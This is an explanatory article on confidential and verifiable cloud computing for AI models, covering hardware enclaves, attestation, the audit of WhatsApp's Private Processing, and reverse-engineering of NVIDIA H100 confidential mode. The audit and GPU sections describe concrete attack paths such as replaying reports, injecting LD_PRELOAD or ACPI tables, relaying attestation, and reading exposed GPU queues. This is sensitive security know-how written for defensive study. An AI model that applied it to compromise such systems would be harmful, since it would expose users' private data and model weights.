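# Confidential and verifiable cloud computing for AI: hardware enclaves, attestation, cost and limits

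## What confidential and verifiable computing are, and who needs them

Confidential computing lets someone run software on another organisation's machine without that organisation being able to read the data while the software works on them. In *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, gives the standard definition as protecting data in use by computing in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". Data in use are the data a processor is currently working on. Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but a program normally has to decrypt data before it can compute with them. Verifiable computing addresses the related problem of how a distant party can check what a machine is running when the people who control the machine may have reasons to mislead that party. Both matter for AI because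 so many people use large models through the cloud, on other organisations' hardware.

### Where a request lies open

Suppose a doctor pastes a patient's history into a chat assistant and asks for a summary. The browser encrypts the text, so nobody on the network between the doctor and the data centre can read it. In an ordinary service, a program at the provider then decrypts the text, may log or filter it, and forwards it to a server with GPUs, the processors that do most of a large model's arithmetic. The text enters the server's main memory and crosses a link called PCIe to a GPU. If the model is too big for one GPU, intermediate results also travel between GPUs. The GPU's memory also holds the weights, which are the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results about the conversation so far. The answer returns by the same route,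 and the provider encrypts it only when sending it back to the doctor.

Everything on that route is unencrypted during computation. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that the model multiplies inputs by weights, and the processor needs direct access to both to do this.

The host is the physical server with its own software. That software includes the hypervisor, which divides the server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer for the customer who rents it. The hypervisor manages the memory of those virtual machines and can therefore read it, as Gloria Z points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026). ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, states in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025)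 that cloud companies have unrestricted access to the memory of the virtual machines they run. The cloud company's administrators can therefore read the patient's history and the weights. So can an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account, another customer who has broken out of a neighbouring virtual machine, and possibly a technician with a probe. If a separate AI company rents the server, its staff can also read the patient's history, because their software decrypts it. These organisations usually have rules about who may look at the data, but the doctor cannot check that anyone follows them.

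### Three parties who do not trust each other

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three roles. The data owner, here the doctor or the hospital, wants the prompt and the answer hidden from everyone else. The model owner built or adapted the model and fears theft of the weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. The operator runs the hardware, and the others worry about its access. But it has a commercial reason to give up that access, because it can then assure customers that it cannot read their data or models.

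Operators also worry that a customer's code may be malicious and try to break into the host, as NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes. Confidential computing does little to address this worry and if anything increases it, because the operator can no longer look inside the customer's workload.

One company often fills two of the roles. A developer that serves its own model from its own data centre is both model owner and operator, so only the user is left to protect. A bank that runs a licensed model in its own server room is both data owner and operator, so the protection serves the model's developer. Regulators and treaty inspectors may come to need the same tools to confirm what a data centre computes without reading its users' chats. Gloria Z, who wrote the essay during a fellowship on AI governance, is mainly interested in this use.

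### The basic terms

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, is a part of a computer isolated by the hardware. The Consortium requires that outsiders be unable to view or change the data inside it, or to change its code. Outsiders include the host's operating system and hypervisor, the operator's staff, and anyone else with physical access to the machine. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual computer that runs as a TEE. The processor encrypts the CVM's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, so the hypervisor can move the memory around but can read only ciphertext.

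A measurement is a cryptographic hash of software or settings, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. The hardware records measurements as the software loads. In attestation, the hardware signs a report of these measurements with its own key, and a remote party checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. In an ordinary cloud, it includes the host's operating system and the hypervisor, which the customer can neither choose nor inspect. Confidential computing removes both from the TCB, leaving the processor, its firmware and whatever runs inside the enclave. NCSC, the Swiss cybersecurity centre, notes that the customer must now trust the hardware supplier instead.

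Sources disagree on how far that trust is justified. The Consortium's stated aim is only to make an attack by the machine's owner no longer "economically or logically viable", and it cautions that a state may judge this differently. ANSSI recommends CVMs as an extra layer of defence but advises customers not to rely on them against a hostile operator who mounts targeted attacks, partly because chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees.

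### Why confidentiality depends on verification

Confidential computing prevents the operator from seeing the data being processed, and verifiable computing lets an outsider check what code is processing it. Confidentiality is worth very little without verifiability, because the hardware keeps others from reaching into the enclave but does not stop the code inside from sending data out. Gloria Z gives the example of a program that forwards everything it receives to another server, which destroys confidentiality completely even though the memory encryption works as designed.

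This can happen without malice. In one of Gloria Z's examples, a user runs a personal AI assistant in an enclave on Amazon's cloud and correctly verifies that the enclave runs the intended software. But the assistant sends prompts over the internet to Claude, which runs outside the enclave, so Anthropic receives the user's data. No attestation report would show a problem.

Unlike that user, the doctor with the chat assistant did not choose the software, and so is in a harder position. A matching hash shows only that the machine runs a particular program, and the doctor still has to find out whether that program keeps the text private or stores it forever. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore hold that the parties must be able to audit the enclave's source code and confirm that its binary was built from that code. If the model owner alone builds the program, the data owner cannot rule out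 an added function that leaks prompts, and the model owner has the same worry about weights if the operator builds it.

ANSSI advises users to be as cautious with products that cloud companies sell as "confidential services" as they would be with the ordinary versions. These products may well run in enclaves, but the provider controls them fully and the user cannot meaningfully attest them.

### Four questions for a fully verifiable system

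A system is fully verifiable if an outsider can answer yes to all four of these questions.

1. Is the hardware genuine? The signature on the attestation report has to come from a real chip with its protections switched on. The evidence for this is a chain of certificates that leads back to the chip's maker. Anyone who obtained a chip's key, or could certify a false one, could sign a report about software that no enclave ever ran.
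2. Is the running software the published software? The hashes in the report must match a release that others can examine, and they must cover everything that affects how the system behaves. In October 2025 ANSSI found that no cloud company's CVMs allowed this for the full chain of software, from the first firmware up to the application, because customers often could not review or replace the early parts.
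3. Does that software do what its publisher promises? No signature can settle this. A program that records every conversation has as valid a hash as one that records none, so somebody competent has to read and test the code.
4. Is nothing else running? An attestation report describes one enclave. The hypervisor on the same machine can start a second CVM with a different model and no monitoring at all, and the isolation that protects the first CVM also prevents it from noticing the second.

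How much each question matters depends on who is asking. The doctor can largely ignore what else the data centre is doing, as long as the patient's history goes only to an enclave that has passed the first three tests. An inspector who wants to know whether a company is secretly training a forbidden model cares most about the last question, which ordinary attestation was not designed to answer.

### From small enclaves to racks of GPUs

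Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) brought enclaves to ordinary computers. SGX arrived in 2015 with the sixth generation of Core processors, according to *Versions*, a documentation page from the vendor enclaive. It protected one process at a time. A developer had to split a program in two and put the sensitive part in the enclave, where it communicated with the rest through narrow, checked channels.

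Early enclaves also had very little memory. On a machine that set aside 128 MB for SGX, enclaves could use 96 MB, according to Intel's *Unable to Find the Size of Enclave Page Cache (EPC)*. A model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs well over a hundred times as much, about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. Server processors were limited to 256 MB until the third generation of Xeon Scalable chips, which raised the limit to as much as 512 GB per socket. Intel attributes the old limit to a tree of hashes that protected the enclave's memory and depended on structures inside the chip. The newer design replaces the tree with a form of encryption that scales with the server's memory.

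The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the move from the first SGX to today's server technology as a trade in which the makers gave up resistance to physical attacks to get very low overhead.

CVMs removed the other obstacle, the need to rewrite programs, because a customer can move an existing application into one without changing its source code. AMD introduced the approach with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), whose current form is SEV-SNP, and Intel followed with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). The TCB is larger, however, because the protected area now includes a whole operating system.

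These protections were not enough for large models while they excluded the GPU. NVIDIA's H100 introduced a confidential mode that extends a CVM's protection to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the following generation, Blackwell, protects prompts, generated text and weights in CPU memory, on the PCIe link, in GPU memory and on the connections between GPUs. NVIDIA presented its newest generation, Vera Rubin, in January 2026, with availability from partners planned for the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale TEE, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in the rack.

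### Why not compute on encrypted data?

*Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) compares four ways to use a language model privately. One is to run the model in an enclave. Users can also run it on their own device, if they can get the weights and have a powerful enough machine. In a third method, several parties compute the answer jointly so that none of them sees the whole input, but they must exchange large amounts of data. The fourth is homomorphic encryption, in which the server works on encrypted data without ever decrypting it.

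Homomorphic encryption keeps the prompt secret without requiring the user to trust the hardware, but it is still far too slow for large models. The usual scheme can only add, multiply and shift encrypted numbers, so engineers must replace a model's other functions with polynomials, and the server must refresh the ciphertext after a certain number of multiplications, which is very slow. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems for models of up to 8 billion parameters, puts the slowdown at roughly four orders of magnitude, which turns one second of ordinary work into nearly three hours. Speeds are improving quickly. In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported processing a 128-token prompt in 366.4 seconds on one H100. By November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and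 colleagues, 2026) had cut that to 94.5 seconds for the same model and prompt length, or 25.3 on eight GPUs. But an H100 can read that model's unencrypted weights from memory in about 5 milliseconds, which suggests that the gap is still around ten thousandfold. Generating an answer is slower still. *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes for each token from Llama-3-8B, and *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026), which kept the whole process on the server, reports 544 seconds for each token from the far smaller GPT-2 small. The server in Fan and colleagues' system also holds the weights unencrypted, which leaves the model owner unprotected, and the Consortium notes that homomorphic encryption by itself cannot show that the server ran the right computation.

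## How a remote machine proves what it is running

An enclave is faster than homomorphic encryption because the processor decrypts the data inside the chip, but the user then has to rely on a remote machine that belongs to someone else. Before sending a prompt, the user's software needs evidence that the machine isolates its memory and is running the expected program.

### Memory that the host cannot read

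On AMD's server chips, a small separate processor called the Secure Processor creates an encryption key for each CVM. It passes the key over an internal channel to the memory controllers, the circuits that move data between the processor and the memory chips. The controllers encrypt whatever the CVM writes to its private memory and decrypt it when the CVM reads it back. The host never receives the key. The CVM's operating system marks which pages of memory are private and leaves some unencrypted to exchange data with the host. Since every CVM needs its own key, the number of available keys limits how many CVMs can run at once. AMD lists 15 keys for its first generation of chips with this feature and 1,006 for the EPYC 9004.

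With encryption alone, a hostile hypervisor could still tamper with memory by swapping two pages of ciphertext, or by saving a page and restoring it later so that the CVM works with old data. AMD's SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of which CVM owns each page, and the processor checks the table when software uses the memory. The encryption also depends on the physical address, so a block the host moves decrypts to nonsense. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper on the system that runs AI features on users' private messages, concludes that a hostile hypervisor can then do little more than stop the CVM from running. This conclusion doesn't cover leaks through timing and similar traces, which AMD largely excludes from its guarantee.

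Intel's TDX puts a piece of Intel software, the TDX module, between the hypervisor and the CVMs. According to Intel, a loader checks Intel's signature on the module, then installs it in a reserved range of memory that the processor encrypts with short-lived keys.

### From boot to a signed quote

Encrypted memory could still contain the wrong program. The host supplies the image from which the CVM starts, and it could supply one that copies every prompt to a file. Measured boot makes such a substitution visible. While the host loads the image, AMD's Secure Processor updates a running hash called the launch digest. AMD gives the rule, slightly simplified, as

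LD := H(LD || page || metadata)

where H is a hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. TDX also records the initial contents of the CVM, and adds four registers that software can extend as the boot continues:

new = H(old || measurement)

Software can extend one of these registers but cannot set it to a value of its choice. Suppose the register starts at zero and the firmware hashes the operating system's kernel, k, into it before starting the kernel, so that the register holds H(0 || k). If the host has substituted a doctored kernel, k′, the register holds H(0 || k′) before that kernel executes its first instruction. The doctored kernel can extend the register again, but to hide it would need an input that turns the current value into the expected one, and a good hash function makes finding such an input infeasible. This works as long as every stage measures the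 next before handing over control. The hardware has to take the first measurement, because no trustworthy software is running yet.

In Meta's system, the launch digest covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's settings and a small initial file system. The initial file system contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks the main file system against it before startup continues, so a single digest fixes the contents of both.

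The hardware then signs the measurements. On AMD chips, the Secure Processor signs them with a key derived from a secret inside the chip and the version numbers of its firmware. On Intel chips, the CVM first obtains a local report, which nobody outside the machine can verify, and passes it to a quoting enclave, a small SGX program outside the CVM. The quoting enclave signs the report to produce a quote, the usual name for this kind of signed evidence. Besides the measurements, a quote lists firmware versions and flags, such as whether debugging is on. It also has a small field, 64 bytes in TDX, that the CVM's own software can fill.

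A certificate chain connects the signature to the chip maker. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the key of the individual chip. The client needs only the root key in advance. A valid signature does not show when the chip made it, so the client also sends a nonce, a random number used only once. It then checks that the evidence contains this nonce.

Finally, the client compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that the approved software should produce. Intel leaves the choice of checks to whoever verifies the quote. The choice matters because a genuine quote can describe the wrong program, or the right program with debugging switched on, which lets the host read its memory.

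### One connection, from request to acceptance

Suppose a WhatsApp user asks for a summary of unread messages. Meta describes a sequence that runs roughly as follows.

1. The phone starts a connection with TLS, the protocol that also secures web pages. Its first message contains a new nonce.
2. Inside the CVM, a program called the attestation agent creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. It bundles the nonce with AMD's certificates and with proofs that an outside log lists the software.
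3. The agent sends the Secure Processor a hash of the public key and a hash of the bundle. The Secure Processor puts both in a report, adds the measurements and firmware versions, and signs it.
4. The agent places the public key, the bundle and the report in a certificate and sends it to the phone.
5. The phone follows the signatures back to AMD's root key, which is built into the app. It checks that AMD has not revoked the intermediate key, that the firmware is recent enough and that the flags satisfy the app's policy.
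6. The phone checks the nonce, the hash of the public key and the log's proofs for the measurements.
7. If everything matches, the phone completes the TLS connection with that public key and sends the messages. If any check fails, it closes the connection without sending them.

The app accepts any measurement for the right kind of software if Cloudflare, the outside company that keeps the log, has signed it as recorded, the entry has not expired, and Meta has not revoked it. The app contains no list of approved hashes, so the comparison with reference values depends on people examining what the log contains.

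The hash of the public key ties the encrypted session to the enclave. A server can complete the TLS connection only if it holds the matching private key, and that key exists only in the CVM's memory. Both sides derive the session's encryption keys during the TLS handshake.

Without that hash, the operator could put its own server between the phone and a genuine CVM. The server would pass the phone's nonce to the CVM, receive a genuine, fresh report, and return it to the phone with the operator's public key. The signature, nonce and measurements would all be correct, so the phone would encrypt its messages to the operator. With the hash in the report, the operator's key would not match the hash. If the server sent the CVM's key instead, the operator could not decrypt the messages without the matching private key.

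An early version of Meta's system left out the nonce, which caused a different problem. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a pre-launch audit by the security company Trail of Bits, found that the attestation report contained the hash of the key but nothing from the phone. An attacker who extracted a private key from a CVM once could therefore keep using it with the old report on an ordinary computer. In the audit's scenario, Meta engineers buy an AMD processor, run the genuine WhatsApp software on it, attack its memory at leisure and take the stolen key back to Meta's network. Meta has since added the nonce, so each connection needs a new report from a real chip.

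### Checking the CPU and GPU together

A large model also needs a GPU, which produces its own signed report. In composite attestation, a verifier checks the evidence from the CVM and the GPU in one procedure. Intel's Trust Authority service does this by verifying the TDX quote itself and forwarding the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. The client receives one signed token with both results, covering up to eight GPUs. Intel cautions that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE, because the CVM controls what is sent to the GPU and establishes trust in it.

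Two genuine reports do not show that the CVM and the GPU are working together. A dishonest host could present a report from a protected GPU in one machine while the CVM sent its data to an unprotected GPU in another. Using the same nonce in both reports would show only that both are fresh. Software inside the CVM has to establish the connection. It requests the GPU's report, sets up an encrypted channel to that same GPU and will not start if a check fails. The client can rely on these checks because the CVM's measurements cover the software that performs them.

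*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the Athens-based security company CENSUS, reports a test of this arrangement on Google's cloud, using early-access machines with TDX processors and H100 GPUs. CENSUS found that attestation of each component generally worked, but compatibility problems on Google's cloud at the time prevented Intel's composite method from working, so the testers linked the two parts themselves. Their server in the CVM created a certificate and put its hash in the TDX quote along with the client's nonce. After verifying the quote, the client opened an encrypted connection to the server and confirmed that it used the same certificate. The client then requested the GPU's attestation over that connection, so the result came from the server identified in the quote, and sent its workload the same way.

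The test also showed that the CVM's measurements have to cover the GPU driver, the software in the CVM that loads the GPU's firmware and communicates with the GPU. The GPU's report covers the firmware but not the driver, so a malicious driver could interfere with the set-up of the encrypted channel while the GPU reported correct measurements. CENSUS therefore recommends verifying the driver through the CPU's side of the attestation.

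The testers could work out only some of the expected measurements for themselves. They predicted one of the boot registers exactly from a public Ubuntu image, and rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source code and obtained the same hash. Google provided a tool for checking the measurement of the CVM's first firmware, but not the firmware's source code. Intel had no procedure for rebuilding the TDX module, so the testers had to accept its hash as given. For these two components, they could confirm that a known binary was running but could not trace it to published code.

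Larger systems produce more attestation reports. In the programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), NVIDIA described it as a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches in a Vera Rubin rack as one trusted system.

### What the measurements leave out

Attestation can fail even when every signature and hash is correct, because an attacker may be able to change something that nobody measured. The WhatsApp audit gives the most detailed public examples. In February 2025, six consultants spent twelve engineer-weeks on it, with full access to the source code and to working machines. They found 28 issues and rated eight of them high severity.

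One flaw concerned environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. WhatsApp's CVM took some of these from an unmeasured disk image that the host supplied. A Meta engineer with access to the host could have hidden a malicious library among the files and set a variable called LD_PRELOAD to make Linux load it into a program. The library could then have copied out users' messages while every phone received the correct measurement.

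The ACPI tables had the same weakness. These tables describe a computer's hardware to its operating system, and they can contain small programs. The consultants added a table for a fake device and used it to write a value of their choice into a test CVM's memory, without changing the launch digest.

Another mistake was that the app checked AMD's firmware version only in the report, which the firmware fills in, and not in the chip's certificate, which also contains the version and is signed by AMD. An attacker who had taken over old, vulnerable firmware could therefore enter a newer version number in the report. Checking the certificate would have exposed this, because old firmware cannot obtain the signing key that belongs to a newer version.

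The table lists the high-severity findings and their status after the auditors' last fix review, in May 2025.

| Finding | Status |
|---|---|
| An old report could serve new connections | Resolved: each report includes the connection's nonce |
| The app relied on the firmware version in the report | Resolved: the app compares it with AMD's certificate |
| The app accepted any AMD chip, including chips outside Meta's control | Partly resolved: Meta logs the certificates of its chips, but outsiders cannot confirm that the chips are sound |
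| The host could inject environment variables | Resolved: the CVM accepts a fixed list, with strict limits on the values |
| The host could inject ACPI tables | Resolved: the CVM compares them with a hash in the launch measurement |
| Outsiders could not rebuild the CVM image from source | Partly resolved: Meta tracks the components better, but full rebuilding is still impossible |
| The app did not restrict which categories of log entry it accepted | Resolved: it accepts only trusted categories |
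| The CVM did not verify the GPU's attestation | Resolved: it does so before starting the main service |

Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. The eight it left open were all of low or informational severity. In one of the partly resolved issues, the app ignored several protective settings that appear in AMD's reports, including one that excludes a type of add-on memory useful for tampering. Meta replied that its kernel did not yet support these settings.

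In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits describes these as flaws in implementation, not in TEEs themselves, and expects them to recur in other deployments. That seems fair, since each system has its own boot process and settings. But the audit was limited in time and did not cover physical attacks or AMD and NVIDIA firmware, so it cannot show that the rest of the system is sound.

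Changes after start-up are harder to catch because the hardware measures software as it loads. If an attacker exploits a bug an hour later, the measurements stay the same. Hess and colleagues raised a version of this problem when they reviewed Meta's plan to put applications in containers, which are packages that the CVM loads separately from its base system. A program in the CVM would measure the containers, so an attacker who broke out of a container could make the CVM report false measurements for it. Meta's white paper, updated in October 2026, describes a system that uses such containers and checks each package against its log proof before loading it, as the auditors had recommended. This keeps out unlogged packages but does not protect against an attack on a logged package that is already running.

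### Who has to be trusted

Every certificate chain ends at a root of trust, a key that the other checks assume can be trusted. For a CVM that key belongs to AMD or Intel, and for a GPU it belongs to NVIDIA. CENSUS says that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's quotes. Intel could therefore sign a false quote that passed every check, although CENSUS considers this unlikely. A thief who extracts the key from a single chip can also forge reports in that chip's name, which matters because WhatsApp's app accepted chips from anywhere. Apple uses two roots in its own service to reduce its dependence on either one.

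Checking quotes is tedious, so many customers also rely on a verification service such as Intel's Trust Authority, which checks the quote and returns a signed token. A client that looks only at the token has to trust the service as well as the chip. CENSUS advises clients to compare the token with the original quote, and during testing it found a bug in Intel's service that showed the need for this check. Clients can avoid relying on the service by downloading Intel's certificates and revocation lists and verifying the quote themselves.

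In its review of TDX, Google accepts that customers may delegate verification to a service such as Intel's or its own Google Cloud Attestation, but holds that they remain responsible for the decision. A customer who rents a CVM from Google and uses Google's verifier relies on Google to check its own machine, which defeats much of the purpose of attestation.

GPUs add a dependence on NVIDIA that is difficult to remove. If NVIDIA's attestation service is unavailable, Intel's composite service returns an error instead of a token. Trust Authority can avoid calling NVIDIA's service by checking the GPU's evidence with its own local verifier, but this verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

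These dependencies matter more when a customer releases secrets, such as the key to an encrypted model, only to a machine that has passed attestation.

### The move to post-quantum signatures

Attestation also depends on the security of the signature algorithms. Intel specifies ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve scheme, for TDX quotes. A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out an ECDSA private key from the public key, and anyone with the private key could sign false quotes. Post-quantum signatures are based on mathematical problems that researchers believe such a computer could not solve.

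Encryption is in some ways the more urgent problem, because an attacker can record traffic today and decrypt it years later. Hess and colleagues listed this among the unresolved issues in WhatsApp's system, and Meta replied that it was working on the change. An attacker can't exploit a weak signature scheme until they are able to forge a quote. But servers stay in use for years, and replacing a signature scheme inside a processor is harder than replacing a website's certificate. Every signature from the chip maker's root key to the quote has to change, as do the GPU's certificates and the software that checks them.

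AMD lists post-quantum support for its EPYC 9006 processors with the note "LMS only". LMS is a hash-based signature scheme in which each key can sign only a limited number of messages. This limit makes it better suited to signing occasional firmware releases than a new attestation report for every connection. It is unclear from AMD's list whether the support covers attestation reports.

ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard from the US standards institute NIST, has no such limit. In December 2026 Anthropic published theoretical results that lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematical structures ML-DSA relies on, according to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). The results pose no practical threat to ML-DSA at the key sizes in use, and Anthropic still considers it one of the strongest public-key algorithms available.

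On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms in their joint statement, so it is unclear whether attestation signatures are affected. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both now plan to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had previously planned.

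## How the protected area is extended to GPUs

A CVM's memory encryption does not protect data sent to devices such as GPUs, network cards and disks. Network cards and disks cannot read the CVM's private memory, so software inside the CVM encrypts the data and copies the ciphertext to shared memory, where the device can read it. This is enough for a disk, which can store ciphertext. But a GPU has to compute on unencrypted data, and an attacker who controls the host can read and alter that data as it crosses the PCIe link. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that the accelerator's debugging and measurement features, such as memory dumps and performance counters, could expose data even if the link were secure.

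### Ways to include an accelerator

The design with the fewest trusted parts puts a single TEE inside the accelerator. The decryption key is available only there. The accelerator either generates the key or receives it from a key service that has checked its attestation. Programs on the CPU pass along ciphertext they cannot read, so they need no enclave. But all work on unencrypted data has to happen on the accelerator, so developers would have to move the tasks that ordinary serving software does on the CPU, such as splitting text into tokens.

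Using two TEEs joined by an encrypted channel avoids this problem. A CVM decrypts the user's request, prepares it and encrypts it again for the accelerator, which has its own isolation and attestation. NVIDIA chose this design, and customers can run existing programs on it unchanged. However, the design is secure only if both TEEs are. The CVM has full authority to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the CVM also gets past the GPU's protection.

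Operators can also attach an accelerator with no protection of its own to a CPU enclave. The CPU or the hypervisor can restrict use of the accelerator to the enclave, or the customer can treat a whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not fully secure, because data travels unencrypted between the CPU and the accelerator. It also requires isolation inside the accelerator and a way to switch off its debugging features. If the hypervisor enforces the restriction, the customer must again trust the operator's software.

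Researchers proposed protected GPUs well before anyone sold one. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, recounts how Graviton, a 2018 design, changed the part of the GPU that processes commands. Its designers could only emulate it because NVIDIA's hardware is closed. HIX (2019) instead changed the link between CPU and GPU, but did not protect against hardware attacks on PCIe or GPU memory. Others tried to avoid hardware changes, for example by having an SGX enclave check the GPU. Only a manufacturer could build the protection into the chip, and NVIDIA did so with its Hopper generation, whose main product is the H100.

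### Inside the H100

NVIDIA has published overviews and patents but has left much of the design undocumented. Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct it on a server with two AMD EPYC processors, SEV-SNP enabled, and eight H100s. They assigned one of the H100s to a CVM. Part of NVIDIA's driver software is open source, so they added code to that part to log its exchanges with the GPU. The closed parts call the encryption library OpenSSL, so they substituted their own version of it and recorded which keys the calls used. They then compared the logs with NVIDIA's patents.

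Four kinds of component handle most of the GPU's security. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware that follows. The GPU System Processor (GSP) runs the GPU's control software and negotiates encryption keys with the CVM. SEC2, a processor that NVIDIA designed or adapted for confidential mode, appears to set up the protected memory and produce the attestation report. It also checks signed commands and wipes memory. The copy engines move data in and out, encrypting or decrypting it on the way. It is not entirely certain which processor does which job, because a talk at NVIDIA's 2023 conference credited the FSP with two of the jobs that the patents assign to SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider this unimportant for security, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

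Most of the GPU's memory becomes the compute protected region, which the host cannot read. Once one of the GPU's compute units has accessed this region, the hardware blocks that unit from accessing any memory outside it, so a GPU program cannot leak a prompt by writing it to memory the host can read. Data leaving the region through a copy engine are encrypted. Data inside the region are unencrypted and protected by blocking access. NVIDIA's threat model excludes an attacker who opens the chip package to probe the memory.

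The GPU must start in a known state before any of this can be trusted. The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, which places it in unprotected memory and gives the FSP its address. The FSP copies a small first stage into the GPU, checks NVIDIA's signature and lets it run. This first stage copies in the main control software, checks that too and starts it. Because the GPU makes its own copy before it checks, the host gains nothing by altering the version left in unprotected memory.

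The driver in the CVM and the GSP then agree on a shared secret using SPDM, an industry standard for mutual authentication and encrypted sessions between a computer and a device. They derive 44 keys from this secret. Thirty-two are for the eight copy engines, each of which has one key per transfer direction for ordinary programs and another per direction for the operating system's kernel. The GSP and SEC2 have six each. Every channel also has a counter that changes with each message, so old ciphertext fails the check if the host resends it.

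NVIDIA fuses a private identity key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses this key to sign an attestation report containing 64 measurement records. A verifier in the CVM follows a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA and asks an NVIDIA service whether any has been revoked. It then downloads the expected measurements from another NVIDIA service and compares them with those in the report. The driver supplies part of the chain, including the root certificate, so the verifier replaces that root with its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

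### The route of a prompt

A prompt that has arrived in the CVM, such as the doctor's patient history, takes roughly this route through an H100.

1. The prompt is in the CVM's private memory. The GPU driver encrypts it with a key for traffic from CPU to GPU.
2. The driver puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer. This is ordinary shared memory, so the host can read it too.
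3. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext across PCIe, verifies that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into the protected region.
4. The GPU computes the answer there, using weights that arrived by the same route.
5. A copy engine encrypts the answer with a different key, for traffic from GPU to CPU, and writes it to the staging buffer.
6. Software in the CVM copies the ciphertext into private memory, verifies it and decrypts it. It can then encrypt the answer for the connection to the doctor.

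Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) outline the same staging buffers in NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. Gu and colleagues could add detail because they saw the closed driver collect its keys and call the encryption library. They could not see how the driver starts a computation on the GPU, and they label their account of that part speculation.

### What the host could still see

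The host normally controls a GPU through registers, small storage cells that hold the GPU's settings and status. These registers appear in a 16 MB window of addresses, and in confidential mode a firewall blocks most of this window. To find out how much, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode off and then on.

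With the mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues describe this as hiding 99.78% of the control registers, which is slightly imprecise because most of the addresses also returned an error or zero with the mode off. The number of addresses with a readable value is a better measure, and it fell by more than 99%, from roughly 333,000 to 1,042. NVIDIA has not published what the remaining registers do or why they must stay open, and the scan tested only what the host could read, not what it could write.

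Gu and colleagues also traced six paths by which the CVM and the GPU exchange data.

| Path | What it carries | What the host could still see or alter |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | The driver's requests and the GPU's replies, with encrypted contents | Message headers and queue positions |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted blocks of up to 4,096 bytes | Timing that hints at the size of a transfer |
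| Memory faults | Encrypted reports of program errors | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
| Unified memory | Commands that manage memory shared between CPU and GPU | The queue for SEC2's signed set-up commands, and its completion signals |
| Memory wiping | Signed commands to erase memory no longer in use | The commands themselves, and the completion signals |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs | User data, weights, GPU programs and their settings | Unknown, because the software is closed |

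The commands to the GSP were the most exposed. An attacker can easily find the message queue in the CVM's large memory because a table that lists the queue's addresses begins with the table's own address. The attacker can check each page of memory for a number that matches the page's address, then use the table to reach the message headers, which are unencrypted. For commands that take up more than one slot in the queue, the number of slots alone is enough to identify the type of command with high accuracy.

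The host can also change the pointers that mark the next message to read or write. Gu and colleagues expect that this could make commands run in the wrong order, run twice or not run at all. They showed that the hypervisor can read the queue, but they do not report an attack that changed the pointers.

Memory wiping has a different weakness. SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so it uses an unprotected signal to report that it has finished a job. An attacker could forge this signal, and the driver might then treat memory as erased when it was not. The erase commands are safer because SEC2 checks their signatures and would reject altered ones. The same check limits what an attacker could do with the exposed queue for unified memory.

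The timing leak looks minor. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers through the GSP over the life of one CVM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so an observer could tell large transfers from small ones. The researchers suggest making every request take the same time or adding random delays.

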